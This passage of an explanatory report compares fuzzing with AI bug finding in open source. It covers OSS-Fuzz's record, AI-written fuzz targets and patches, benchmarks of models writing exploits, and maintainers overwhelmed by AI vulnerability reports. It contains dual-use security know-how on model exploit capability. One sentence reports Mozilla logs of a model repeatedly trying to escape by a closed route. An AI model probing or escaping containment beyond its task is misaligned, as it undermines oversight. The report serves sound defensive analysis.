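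The fixes often went unannounced as well. Security teams commonly use CVE records, a public list of known vulnerabilities with an identifier for each, to learn which updates are urgent. Ding and Le Goues could match only 98 of the OSS-Fuzz bugs to a CVE, though the service had found thousands of memory errors. That count is conservative, since a record need not mention OSS-Fuzz. But if nobody files a record, the hospital in the image library example sees a routine update and has no particular reason to install it quickly.

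### Fuzz targets that quietly stopped working

A maintainer who hears nothing from OSS-Fuzz can't tell whether the code is sound or the fuzzing is no longer effective. According to Google's *FAQ*, a target that runs for days without finding anything may have covered all the code it can reach, in which case only new targets would help. The code also keeps changing. In the data from Shirai and colleagues, the median share of code covered across all projects rose over time, but within a single project there was on average no relationship between the number of fuzzing sessions and coverage. In the most extreme case, the encryption library mbedtls, the code kept growing while the number of lines the fuzzers executed stayed nearly constant, so the untested part grew with every release.

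*An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2025) is the most direct study of what happens to neglected fuzz targets, also called harnesses. Many kept finding bugs for a surprisingly long time, but maintained targets reached more code and found more bugs, and neglected ones could lose effectiveness without anyone noticing. The researchers added monitoring to OSS-Fuzz to warn of this, and they advise maintainers to revisit their targets after adding features, changing how the program checks its input or moving to a new major version.

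Fuzzing of new code sometimes stops because Google's machines can no longer build the project. Kato and colleagues cite a finding that about 9.4% of builds fail. For *Keeping Fuzzers on Duty* (2026), researchers collected 1,820 logs of failed builds up to June 2026. They could reproduce 128 of the failures, from 113 projects, and now use them to test tools that repair builds automatically.

The benefits were also uneven. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) found that only 563 of the 1,311 projects in OSS-Fuzz had ten or more resolved bug reports. Some of the rest had only just joined. For the others, the researchers thought it unlikely that years of fuzzing had found almost nothing because the code was sound, and suspected faulty set-ups or targets that tested the code only superficially. That may be unfair to small projects and to those written in languages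 that prevent memory errors. In the sample they studied, C++ projects were less than half of the total but had about 77% of the bugs.

Google lets volunteers fuzz a project whose maintainers aren't interested. It keeps their fuzz targets in its own repository and warns that these "may quickly bitrot" because nobody tests them alongside the project's code. The volunteers may not get to see the security bugs that the fuzzing finds. Google gives libxml2 as one example of this arrangement.

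### Flaws that attackers used anyway

Google runs a similar service, syzbot, for operating system kernels, the core programs that control a computer's hardware. It sends most of its reports to public mailing lists, without the private period that OSS-Fuzz allows. Ding and Le Goues cite a study of 2,269 syzbot bugs in which the median fix took 38 days for Linux and under 20 for BSD systems. For years syzbot has reported Linux crashes faster than developers have fixed them, and its public list of open bugs, which attackers can also read, has held hundreds of entries.

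Even a prompt fix may not protect users if no one tells phone makers that it matters. In November 2017 syzbot found a flaw in Binder, the part of the Linux kernel that Android apps use to communicate with one another. Kernel developers had fixed it by early 2018. But nobody gave the flaw a CVE number, and Google left the fix out of Android's monthly security bulletins, so many phones already on sale never received it, including Google's own Pixel 2. In September 2019, after the flaw had been public for most of two years, Project Zero learned that attackers were using an exploit for it. The flaw is now listed as CVE-2019-2215 and known as Bad Binder. It is not publicly known whether the attackers found it through syzbot's report, the fix or their own work.

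Google's fuzzers had tested the image library libwebp for years but missed a flaw that attackers exploited in 2023. Apple and the research group Citizen Lab reported it that September. Some WebP images contain tables that tell the program how to decompress the picture. The library set aside enough memory for the largest tables that a valid file could need, then filled in the tables before checking that the file was valid. To overflow that memory, an attacker had to make several tables as large as the rules allow and follow them with a malformed one.

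A coverage-guided fuzzer is badly suited to finding such an image. Filling a large table runs the same code as filling a small one, so the fuzzer records no new coverage and discards the inputs that are getting closer. Coverage reports would have shown those lines as tested. Google drew the same lesson from a different bug a year later, writing that line coverage "is not a guarantee that a function is free of bugs" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2024).

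Keller and colleagues found that only 9.2% of 18,794 OSS-Fuzz bugs in projects with a suitable CVE record were of the same type as one of the project's known vulnerabilities. They concluded that fuzzers are far from comprehensive. That is probably true, but the figure is weak evidence for it because it measures the share of fuzzing bugs that resemble known vulnerabilities, not the share of vulnerabilities that fuzzing could have caught. The overlap would also be low if fuzzing removed most memory errors before release.

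### Fuzz targets written by language models

Google began using language models to write fuzz targets in August 2023 because a shortage of good targets was holding back many projects. The system picks a function that existing targets barely reach and gives the model the function's code and some context about the project. The model writes a target, and the system compiles it and returns any errors for the model to fix. The system then runs the target and examines the crashes, because a badly written target can misuse a library and crash even when the library has no bug.

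By November 2024, AI-generated fuzz targets had found 26 new vulnerabilities. The targets covered more than 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 C and C++ projects, according to SC Media, or roughly 1,400 lines per project. One of the 26 was a memory error in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. Google said that existing human-written targets could not have discovered it. A person could have written a new target for that function, but nobody had. The flaw was fairly minor, with a severity score of 4.3 out of 10, and OSS-Fuzz had already found thousands of other vulnerabilities by then. The model that produced all 26 findings is now several generations out of date.

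Others have since used AI to audit projects' existing fuzzing targets. FuzzingBrain, a research system built on language models, has reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, most of them through audits of OSS-Fuzz targets. Maintainers have confirmed 43 and fixed 36. Repairing a broken OpenSSL target exposed an error that had been in the library for 25 years. OpenSSL is among the most closely watched open source projects, so less prominent ones probably have broken targets too.

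Since July 2026, OSS-Fuzz has attached ready-made patches to some of its reports (Kilian and Ingram, 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*). Google's AI agent CodeMender receives the crash and the surrounding code, looks for the root cause and writes a fix. The system then checks that the patched program compiles, no longer crashes and still passes its tests. For now, this covers only memory errors in C and C++ projects. Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that finding more vulnerabilities adds to maintainers' burden, and that many maintainers have received AI-written patches that took more effort to review than they were worth. Google's engineers therefore review each patch during the trial period, and Google sends none to projects that restrict AI-written code.

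### What a tool alone would have supplied

OSS-Fuzz gave projects free software, free computing, private bug reports and help from paid staff. Access to a tool provides only some of these. Anyone could already download the fuzzers, yet more than a third of the projects in the 2025 study had a bug that surfaced in the first session, so free tools had not been enough to get those bugs found. Some maintainers may have fuzzed their code beforehand and missed them, but a bug that turns up on the first day usually means that nobody had looked in the right place.

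Free fuzzing services gave open source projects valuable computing. In 2017 Google's machines were processing 10 trillion inputs a day for 47 projects. At a thousand inputs per second, a reasonable speed for a small program, the average project would have needed about 2,500 machines. No volunteer could pay for that, though finding the early bugs took far less computing. Cost is also a problem with AI. Kilian and Ingram consider continuous scanning of large codebases with the strongest models too expensive for most projects, so a maintainer allowed to use such a model might still be unable to afford it.

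Private reporting matters mainly when someone other than the maintainer runs the fuzzer, because maintainers who run their own see the crashes first. Projects that Google turns away can run their own copy of ClusterFuzz, which is public and includes private reports and automatic checks of fixes. But making a fuzzer public does not oblige the people who use it to report what they find. OSS-Fuzz guaranteed that the party with the most computing power would tell maintainers first and wait up to 90 days before telling anyone else.

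The paid staff are the hardest part to replace. Before Google automated the work, its security team reported many bugs by hand and followed them until they were resolved (Google, 2018). Google also pays outsiders to set up and improve fuzzing for open source projects, with rewards of up to $15,000 for an ideal integration and up to $5,000 for extending a single project's coverage (*OSS-Fuzz Reward Program Rules*). Most of the failures in this record happened because nobody did this kind of work, such as updating targets, investigating crashes or passing a kernel fix on to phone owners.

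Language models change this somewhat because they can write fuzz targets and draft patches, which is part of the work a fuzzer leaves to people. A project that cannot use a strong model in 2026 may therefore lose more than a project without AFL did in 2015. But a project can benefit without running the model itself. The maintainers who receive CodeMender's patches get them through a service they had already joined, and Google pays for the model and the engineers who check its work.

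## How AI bug finding differs from fuzzing

The argument from fuzzing assumes that AI bug finders resemble fuzzers in the ways that helped defenders. In Google's service, a language model mostly assists a fuzzer, but stronger models also search for flaws on their own. As bug finders, these models look like a better version of the same kind of tool. The comparison is much weaker beyond bug finding, because the strongest models can also build attacks that exploit the flaws they find.

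### How an AI agent looks for a flaw

To have an AI agent look for bugs in the image library, someone gives it the code, a computer to build and run it on, and an instruction. When Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview, their instruction was essentially a one-paragraph request to find a security vulnerability. They ran the model in a container cut off from the internet and had it rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. They then ran separate copies on different files so that the copies would not all report the same flaw, starting with the highest-rated files.

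The copy of the model working on the file that opens images might notice that the code multiplies width by height without limiting either number. It would then create an image with enormous dimensions, run the library on it with AddressSanitizer, and see whether the program crashes. If it doesn't, the agent can add debugging messages, read more of the code and try another image. Once the program crashes, the agent writes a report with steps to reproduce the crash. A fresh copy of the model then checks whether the bug is real and matters to more than a handful of users.

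A fuzzer could find the same image by trying thousands of mutations a second, without any knowledge of images. In both cases the sanitizer confirms the error, and the maintainers get an input they can run themselves.

Many systems combine the two methods. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) separates agents in which the model directs the search from fuzzers that use a model only to write inputs. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a system between these two, in which the model marks suspicious points in the code and works with a fuzzer to test them. The system found 41 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 19 projects already in OSS-Fuzz, and maintainers have confirmed 26 of them.

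### What each method finds

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to see whether automated systems could find and repair flaws in open source software. The organizers planted flaws in copies of real projects, including curl and libxml2. They modeled most of the flaws on old vulnerabilities but wrote them from scratch, so that language models could not have seen them in training. In the final, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws.

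In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether an ordinary fuzzer could match that result by running one on the planted flaws three times for up to six hours. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, or 34 of 63 overall. The teams' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed. The fuzzer often missed them because triggering them required a valid spreadsheet file or text in a particular encoding, which random changes to bytes rarely produce.

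Zhang and colleagues gave the fuzzer an advantage by running it only on the fuzz targets that led to a flaw. The AI systems had help too, because 15 of the 22 flaws the fuzzer missed were in challenges that pointed the systems to recently changed code, which narrows the search a great deal.

Mythos Preview has since found flaws in code that people had fuzzed for years. Fuzzing researchers often test the video library FFmpeg, and the model found a flaw there that dates from 2010. The library numbers the slices of each video frame, and the error appears only when a frame has 65,536 slices, while ordinary frames have a handful. Each extra slice presumably runs the same code as the last, so a coverage-guided fuzzer would miss the flaw for the same reason it missed the one in libwebp. Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker would struggle to exploit the FFmpeg flaw.

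Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists a similar Firefox bug that took a table of more than 65,535 rows to trigger and that fuzzers had missed for years. Other bugs on the list involve misplaced trust. In one, an attacker who had already taken over the part of the browser that runs a web page could pass any image to a more privileged part for use as wallpaper. This need not cause a crash, so a fuzzer watching for crashes would miss it.

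### Preparation and cost

*Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026), by Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, describes a system in which a language model follows a fixed procedure to take over much of the preparation that fuzzing needs.

An agent that writes its own tests cuts the preparation further, in principle to one paragraph of instructions. Mozilla says anyone can start with very simple prompts, but its own system needed much more. Its engineers built the system on their fuzzing infrastructure and had to adjust it a lot to remove duplicates, track bugs and ship fixes in a way that suited Firefox. The image library's two maintainers have no such infrastructure, though they also have far less code to search.

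Fuzzing costs little to continue once it is set up, whereas an agent uses paid model time on every attempt. A thousand attempts on the OpenBSD operating system cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The attempt that produced the most serious finding cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which attempt that would be. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) gives a ceiling of roughly $420 to $830 per finding, taking "several dozen" as 24 to 48 and excluding the cost of checking and repair.

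*Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent about $1.2 million in model credits, or nearly $1,300 per flaw, to find 948 flaws in Linux that could give users more control of a machine than they should have. Fratric's fuzzer found 17 bugs in Safari in 2017 for about $1,000 in total, but Safari had evidently had little fuzzing of that kind, while people have been searching Linux for decades. Security engineer Niels Provos wrote on APNIC's blog that he paid $30 to $150 per codebase using public models. A volunteer could afford that once, but perhaps not after every change to the code.

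### How many reports are real

By May 22, 2026, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open source projects. The scan produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real. That rate covers only candidates rated high or critical, so it may not hold for the other 16,817.

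The severity ratings were less reliable. The reviewers confirmed 1,094 of the 1,752 reports as high or critical, so more than a third were either false or less serious than the model had rated them. In April, human reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of a much smaller sample of 198 reports.

Also, a real bug is not always a vulnerability. An Anthropic team sent Mozilla 112 reports from the earlier model Opus 4.6, and every one described a real bug. Pesoli and colleagues point out that only 22 of them counted as vulnerabilities, so Mozilla had to read about five reports for each vulnerability.

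Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports that engineers reproduced all 27 candidates for unplanted flaws that systems found in the AI Cyber Challenge, but that some did not count as security problems. The document library Apache POI, for instance, warns its users to expect any kind of error when it processes a file. OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the 27, and nobody had fixed it. Stenberg describes an AI scanning effort in which 41 of 45 findings about curl were actual problems, but most were so theoretical that no user had ever run into them.

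Fuzzers also produce many unimportant crashes. But an AI report includes a written argument for why the bug is dangerous, and maintainers need more time to check that argument than to rerun an input.

### Writing the repair

The best reason to expect more from AI than from fuzzing is that AI can write fixes, which a fuzzer cannot do. The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, submitting patches in an average of 45 minutes.

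Speed is a poor guide to whether such a patch is correct. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simpler AI agents, both using a model from early 2025, and had people review every patch that passed the automatic checks. Among these patches, 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's were wrong. When a program looped forever, the agents tended to cap the number of loops without fixing the underlying mistake. The two highest-scoring teams in the competition did better, with about 80% of their patches correct, but two other teams got less than a third right.

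*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, October 2026) also found weak repairs. It tested AI systems in five software environments that had never been public, so no model could have memorized the answers. The systems scored higher at repair than at attack in two of the five and lower in three. Even after a defense had stopped the first attack, another attack got through in 92 of 524 later tests. These tests were not independent of one another, so the exact rate deserves little weight, but they show that a patch that stops one exploit may not stop the next. The image library's maintainers would still have to understand the fix before accepting it.

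### How much of the gain came from the restricted model

Mozilla fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had identified in Firefox 150, and rated 180 of them high-severity. That was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. In between, Mozilla had also built its own system for running models and spread the work across many machines. It credits both the better models and the better methods for the increase, and its figures don't separate their effects.

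Methods other than Mythos also seem to have worked that month. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Other models running in the same system found about 37 of them, and older techniques such as fuzzing found about as many. So a project without Mythos could have found many bugs if it had Mozilla's engineers.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, finds that the gain in bug finding is hard to determine. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 large organizations jumped when Mythos Preview appeared, and in May they were 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

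Curl is the best evidence for the view that Mythos is no better than earlier tools. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) stresses that the scan found just one vulnerability, and he saw "no evidence" that the model went beyond those tools. But other AI scanners had already checked curl, so it was about the hardest target available.

Provos goes further and argues that the software directing a model matters more than the model. Using Anthropic's public models, he reproduced Mythos's best-known OpenBSD find, a flaw he had added himself in 1998. He also found a new flaw in a widely used library with GLM 5.1, an open-weight model. The new flaw is stronger evidence, because in the OpenBSD case he knew which code to search and steered the models by hand. As Pesoli and colleagues argue, pointing a model at the right code removes most of the work of discovery.

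### From a crash to an attack

For the image library, a fuzzer's best result is an image that makes a viewer crash. An attacker wants the viewer to run his code, which requires controlling exactly what the program overwrites despite protections against this. Pesoli and colleagues think this difference helps explain why attacks on well-defended products stayed expensive after fuzzers made crashes easy to find.

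Anthropic's tests suggest that Mythos Preview narrowed the gap abruptly. Carlini and colleagues ran models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects and graded the worst crash each model could produce. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) then reported results on two benchmarks led by university researchers. In ExploitBench, a model attacks 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. ExploitGym covers 898 known flaws in that engine, Linux and OSS-Fuzz projects, with two hours for each and some standard protections switched off.

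| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz projects: crashes in the two mildest grades | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| OSS-Fuzz projects: complete takeover of the program | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitBench: full control of the engine, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym: successful attack through the intended flaw, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |

The number of mild crashes roughly doubled, while complete attacks rose from almost none to a substantial number. The ten programs the model took over were fully patched, so it had to find the flaws as well as exploit them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly tests of exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

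These tests still leave out much of what a real attack involves. The two benchmarks give the model a known flaw, and ExploitBench supplies the fix as well. Taking control of a browser usually requires several exploits in a row, one for each layer of protection. Mozilla's logs show the model repeatedly trying to escape by a route that an earlier design change had closed. *ExploitGym* (2026) concludes that exploitation remains hard for most models, but that the strongest can get past widely used defenses in a fair share of cases.

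### What carries over from fuzzing

Much of what happened with fuzzing should also hold for AI bug finding. The first scan of neglected code will probably find the most bugs, and a project that fixes them leaves fewer for anyone who later uses a similar tool. The single flaw found in curl fits that pattern. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla also reported that Mythos Preview found no entirely new class of bug, which suggests that defenders are working through a stock of familiar mistakes. Because agents can also draft fixes, defenders might gain more from them than they did from fuzzers.

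The fuzzer AFL let anyone find crashes, but turning a crash into an attack still took a rare skill. Most people who found a bug that a volunteer had left open for a month could do little harm with it. Models that write exploits remove some of this accidental protection, first for the projects that take longest to fix bugs. Attackers do have easier options than new exploits, such as stolen passwords. Pesoli and colleagues cite a Verizon report in which attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in only 20% of breaches. That share could grow if exploits become easier to write.

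AI bug finding also differs from fuzzing in who controls the tool. Nobody could take AFL back once people had downloaded it, but a company that hosts a model can raise the price, refuse a request or switch the model off, as Anthropic did in June. It can also cut off an attacker it catches. Pesoli and colleagues add that when few people can run a model, outsiders can't measure its false alarms or the work it creates for maintainers. So the history of fuzzing is a fair guide to what defenders can find, but a poor guide to how quickly attackers can use the bugs that remain.

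### Opening discovery and restricting exploitation

If the comparison with fuzzing fails because models can also write exploits, a company could let everyone use its models to find flaws and reserve exploit writing for approved users. Maintainers would then keep most of the benefits they got from fuzzing. Mozilla's practice suggests they could manage without exploit writing, since its engineers generally don't build exploits to judge a bug. They look at the symptoms Address Sanitizer reports and assume an attacker could exploit any such bug with enough effort. Fable 5's refusals already come close to this division, and since October 2026 Anthropic has offered three tiers of access, with less blocking for approved security professionals.

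The objection is that finding, fixing and exploiting a flaw draw on the same reasoning. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to write exploits. The ability came with general progress in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at patching. A company can train a model to refuse a request, but it can't easily remove the understanding needed to answer it without making the model worse at fixing flaws.

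It is also hard to say where discovery stops. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of 430 tasks, divides each into an analysis that explains the flaw, a proof of concept that demonstrates it, and an exploit that uses it to do damage. It notes that public code collections use "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently.

Maintainers most need the middle step, the demonstration. Provos argues that reports without one waste defenders' time. To confirm how serious his own find was, he needed exploit work that the public model would not complete. Epoch AI attributes part of Mythos Preview's low false-alarm rate to its skill with exploits. A rule strict enough to block demonstrations would therefore leave maintainers with more reports to check by hand.

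If a rule allows AI models to demonstrate flaws, an image that crashes a library can prove the flaw to its maintainers but also show an attacker where to begin. The attacker would still have to turn the crash into control of the program, so blocking models from helping with that step would withhold something valuable, unless the attacker has another model that can do it.

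## Why fixing lags behind finding

An image file that crashes an image library can convince the library's two maintainers that a flaw is real, but their users stay exposed until the maintainers write and release a fix. Across open source, fixes have fallen far behind reports. According to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026), the company had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects by November 2, 2026, and knew of fixes for 629. A project that can't keep up with the flaws other people report may gain little from access to a restricted model that would help it find more.

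### From a report to a release

The steps are easiest to follow at curl because Stenberg often writes about them. In September 2025, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), the project received three or four security reports a week. Seven experienced maintainers handled them, and on average one of them replied within an hour. Assessing a report took from hours to several days, and most reports did not describe a security problem.

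Maintainers assess a report by trying to reproduce the problem, which AI has made much easier. According to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), reports now often include a working demonstration, which used to be complicated for the reporter to produce and now takes "a prompt or two." But the reports run to hundreds of lines and tend to be repetitive, so maintainers spend more time reading.

They also have to check whether they already know about the bug. If several people run similar models on the image library, its maintainers may receive the same overflow three times, described in three ways. A single finder can also report the same bug more than once. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered several of its totals in November after discovering that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of its other findings.

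Then somebody has to decide how serious the bug is. In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg estimated that understanding a report and deciding whether it describes a vulnerability takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer. Suppose a model finds that the image library crashes if a program closes an image twice and then reads its width. That is a vulnerability only if some real program might do it, and the maintainers are better placed than the model to judge that.

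Outside reviewers can't entirely take over this judgment. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Anthropic says this is because projects often have their own severity rules, which Claude does not see. Maintainers can't just ignore the minor flaws either. If curl refuses a CVE record for a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will issue one.

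Stenberg says curl's maintainers can usually fix a flaw quickly once they have confirmed it. Other projects seem to find fixing harder. In May, Anthropic said that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow its reports because they needed more time to design patches. Both accounts may be true, since a patch that arrives after two weeks may have taken only a few hours of work.

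Curl ships most security fixes in its next regular release. Fixing an application built from many open source components takes more steps. Each component needs its own patch and its own new release, in sequence, according to an Association for Computing Machinery article summarized in Zorz's *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (2026).

### When the hours run out

By October 2026 curl was receiving about ten reports a day, and Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of October 24 that he had spent most of that week sorting them. If each report takes four hours to assess, which is at the low end of his estimate, each day's reports would take forty hours, a full working week. The image library's maintainers, with perhaps five spare hours a week each, could assess two or three reports a week and would then have no time left to fix anything.

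In response, curl has asked people since October 26 to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in its public bug tracker, keeping only high and critical ones private. Stenberg writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that the key maintainers were overloaded and that the change was a matter of survival. He hopes outsiders will help assess reports and check fixes before release. Under the old system, people with AI tools searched each newly published fix for omissions and similar mistakes only after it had shipped.

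Over 90% of curl's submissions in recent years rated below high severity, so the private stage of coordinated disclosure has largely ended for most of them. Stenberg concedes that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws. Restrictions on bug-finding models are meant to allow time for private repair, but curl's maintainers decided they could no longer work that way for minor flaws.

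### What maintainers say about the reports

For a long time, the trouble with AI bug reports was fabrication. In his talk, Stenberg describes a report about a function that did not exist, with an invented crash and invented evidence. Curl stopped paying rewards for bug reports on February 1, 2026, because the team could not keep up with false ones. He says such reports have practically disappeared since the spring, although every one of the hundreds of reports curl received over the following months involved AI. The new reports are harder to dismiss because they are mostly accurate.

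Curl's experience with Anthropic's scanning service shows what this looks like. The project asked to join in late October, and on November 5 it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. A much-quoted early count had curl rejecting 19 of the first 34 as vulnerabilities. The team has since finished, and Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the final verdicts:

| Curl's verdict | Reports |
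|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Curl decided that 40 of the 45 reports did not describe vulnerabilities, but agreed that 41 described something worth fixing. It had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability, so it would probably have accepted more of them a year earlier. Stenberg considers the reports high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities, and says the project may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

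His account of the security company AISLE is much more positive. Its engineers spent about a year running their AI tools on curl, which led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found there. Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) notes that AISLE's employees have also written several dozen changes to curl's code. AISLE supplied skilled people along with the tool, and some of them did work that would otherwise have fallen to the maintainers.

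In his talk, Stenberg named more than two dozen other projects under the same pressure, including Django, Git, Python and the Linux kernel. But some maintainers want more reports. By October, Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked findings to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

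### How many Glasswing flaws have fixes

Anthropic publishes two records of the flaws its models find in open source code. The dashboard gives running totals. The ledger has a coded entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and the company adds the project's name and the type of flaw once the disclosure period ends. The two records give very different numbers of fixes:

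| Anthropic's figures as of | Candidate flaws | Reported to maintainers | Patched (dashboard) | Fixed (ledger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22, 2026 | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 27 |
| Late August 2026 | 26,153 | about 2,300 | 421 | 202 |
| November 2, 2026 | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 217 |

The May reports covered 281 projects, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a mailing-list post by an Oracle engineer (Coopersmith, 2026). Garrity collected the August figures for his September analysis. The total of about 2,300 is the sum of the ledger entries he counted as reported (2,096) and fixed (202).

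Garrity's angrier update in November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), compared 37,966 findings with 217 fixes and called the result "a staggering failure." Anthropic's more flattering figures, 5,087 reported and 629 patched, were still appearing in the press at the end of November, for instance in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). All four numbers are from November 2, so they differ because people counted different things.

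Anthropic's 37,966 "candidates" are every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone checked them. More than 30,000 of them had not reached a maintainer, so no maintainer could have fixed them. Garrity's comparison therefore reflects Anthropic's slow checking more than projects' slow repairs. Anthropic acknowledged the slow checking in October, when it reported in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of some 29,000 candidates.

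The gap between the 629 flaws listed as "patched upstream" and the 217 listed as "fixed" is harder to explain. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched upstream when a patch lands after it sent the report, whether or not the maintainer replied. It does not define "fixed," but most likely applies that label when it publishes a flaw's details, which under its 2026 policy generally happens 45 days after a patch. Garrity's research supports the higher number. He found 442 CVEs in public records that he could credit to Anthropic, about twice the ledger's count of fixes, and projects normally publish a CVE along with a fix. Some of the 442 may come from work outside this program.

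Anthropic defines a duplicate as a repeat of one of its own findings, so the ledger's 1,654 duplicates don't support Garrity's further suggestion that other people had found and fixed the bugs while Anthropic delayed reporting them. The 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them are better evidence for his point. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the models, so both have a commercial interest in how the program looks. Bruce Schneier, who sells neither, complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) that something about the numbers seemed "fishy" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details.

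The dashboard's totals suggest that maintainers can fix only so many flaws at a time. From late May to late August, Anthropic sent them about 700 new reports, and they patched 324 flaws. Over the next ten weeks it sent about 2,800 reports, and they patched 208. Maintainers fixed about three flaws a day in both periods, though reports arrived about five times as fast in the second. Anthropic may miss patches that projects ship without an announcement, and maintainers will fix some of the autumn's flaws later. Many of the autumn reports had not been checked by a person, so they may also have been less urgent. Still, if maintainers had had time to spare, the extra reports should have led to at least some rise in fixes.

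### Companies that fix their own code

Companies have patched their own software much faster. In May, Anthropic reported that business customers had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using Claude Security, which ran Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. The open source projects had patched 97 flaws that Anthropic reported, most of them found by the restricted Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

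The comparison is rough because Anthropic didn't say how many companies took part, how serious the flaws were or how many the tool found that nobody fixed. Thousands of engineers may have shared the 2,100 repairs. But a company can order an engineer to fix a bug, judge its severity by its own rules and update its own servers the next day without telling anyone. The image library's maintainers have to fit the repair around their jobs and then persuade users to install it.

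A weaker model used by people with time for repairs was associated with far more fixes than a stronger model whose findings went to people without that time. This is the best evidence that open source projects lack labor more than the ability to find bugs.

### What AI-written patches add

AI might supply some of that labor. Google's CodeMender agent, whose patches now accompany some OSS-Fuzz reports, contributed 72 security fixes to open source projects between April and October 2025, some to projects with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. Those fixes are useful, but they are few compared with the thousands of reports Anthropic alone sent in 2026.

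Many of the 45 reports sent to curl came with a proposed fix. Stenberg, curl's maintainer, found that some of these fixes were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the long report and write the fix. One report was completely wrong, and its patch would have introduced the vulnerability the report described. Thirteen days after the email arrived, curl had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems.

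That speed fits Stenberg's remark that the fix is usually the quick part. If he is right, AI-written patches mostly speed up a step that was not delaying curl's fixes. They would help more in a project whose maintainers struggle to design repairs, as some of Anthropic's correspondents apparently did. But those maintainers would also be the least able to spot a bad patch, and in tests on the AI Cyber Challenge's planted flaws, bad patches often passed automatic checks.

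Outside contributors also submit AI-written changes. Stenberg reported a steep rise in these during the autumn and suspected that some contributors did not understand what they were submitting. Curl now limits each contributor to two open proposed changes at a time.

### Does access matter if nobody has time?

Pesoli and colleagues break the cost of repair into parts. The average cost of one accepted fix is roughly

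(G + V + R + T) / (N × s)

where G is the cost of generating candidate reports, V the cost of checking them, R the cost of preparing tests and patches, and T the cost of the maintainers' review and release work. N is the number of candidates, and s is the share that are real vulnerabilities. A cheaper model lowers G, and a more accurate one raises s. If V and T are much larger than G, making the model cheaper or free changes almost nothing.

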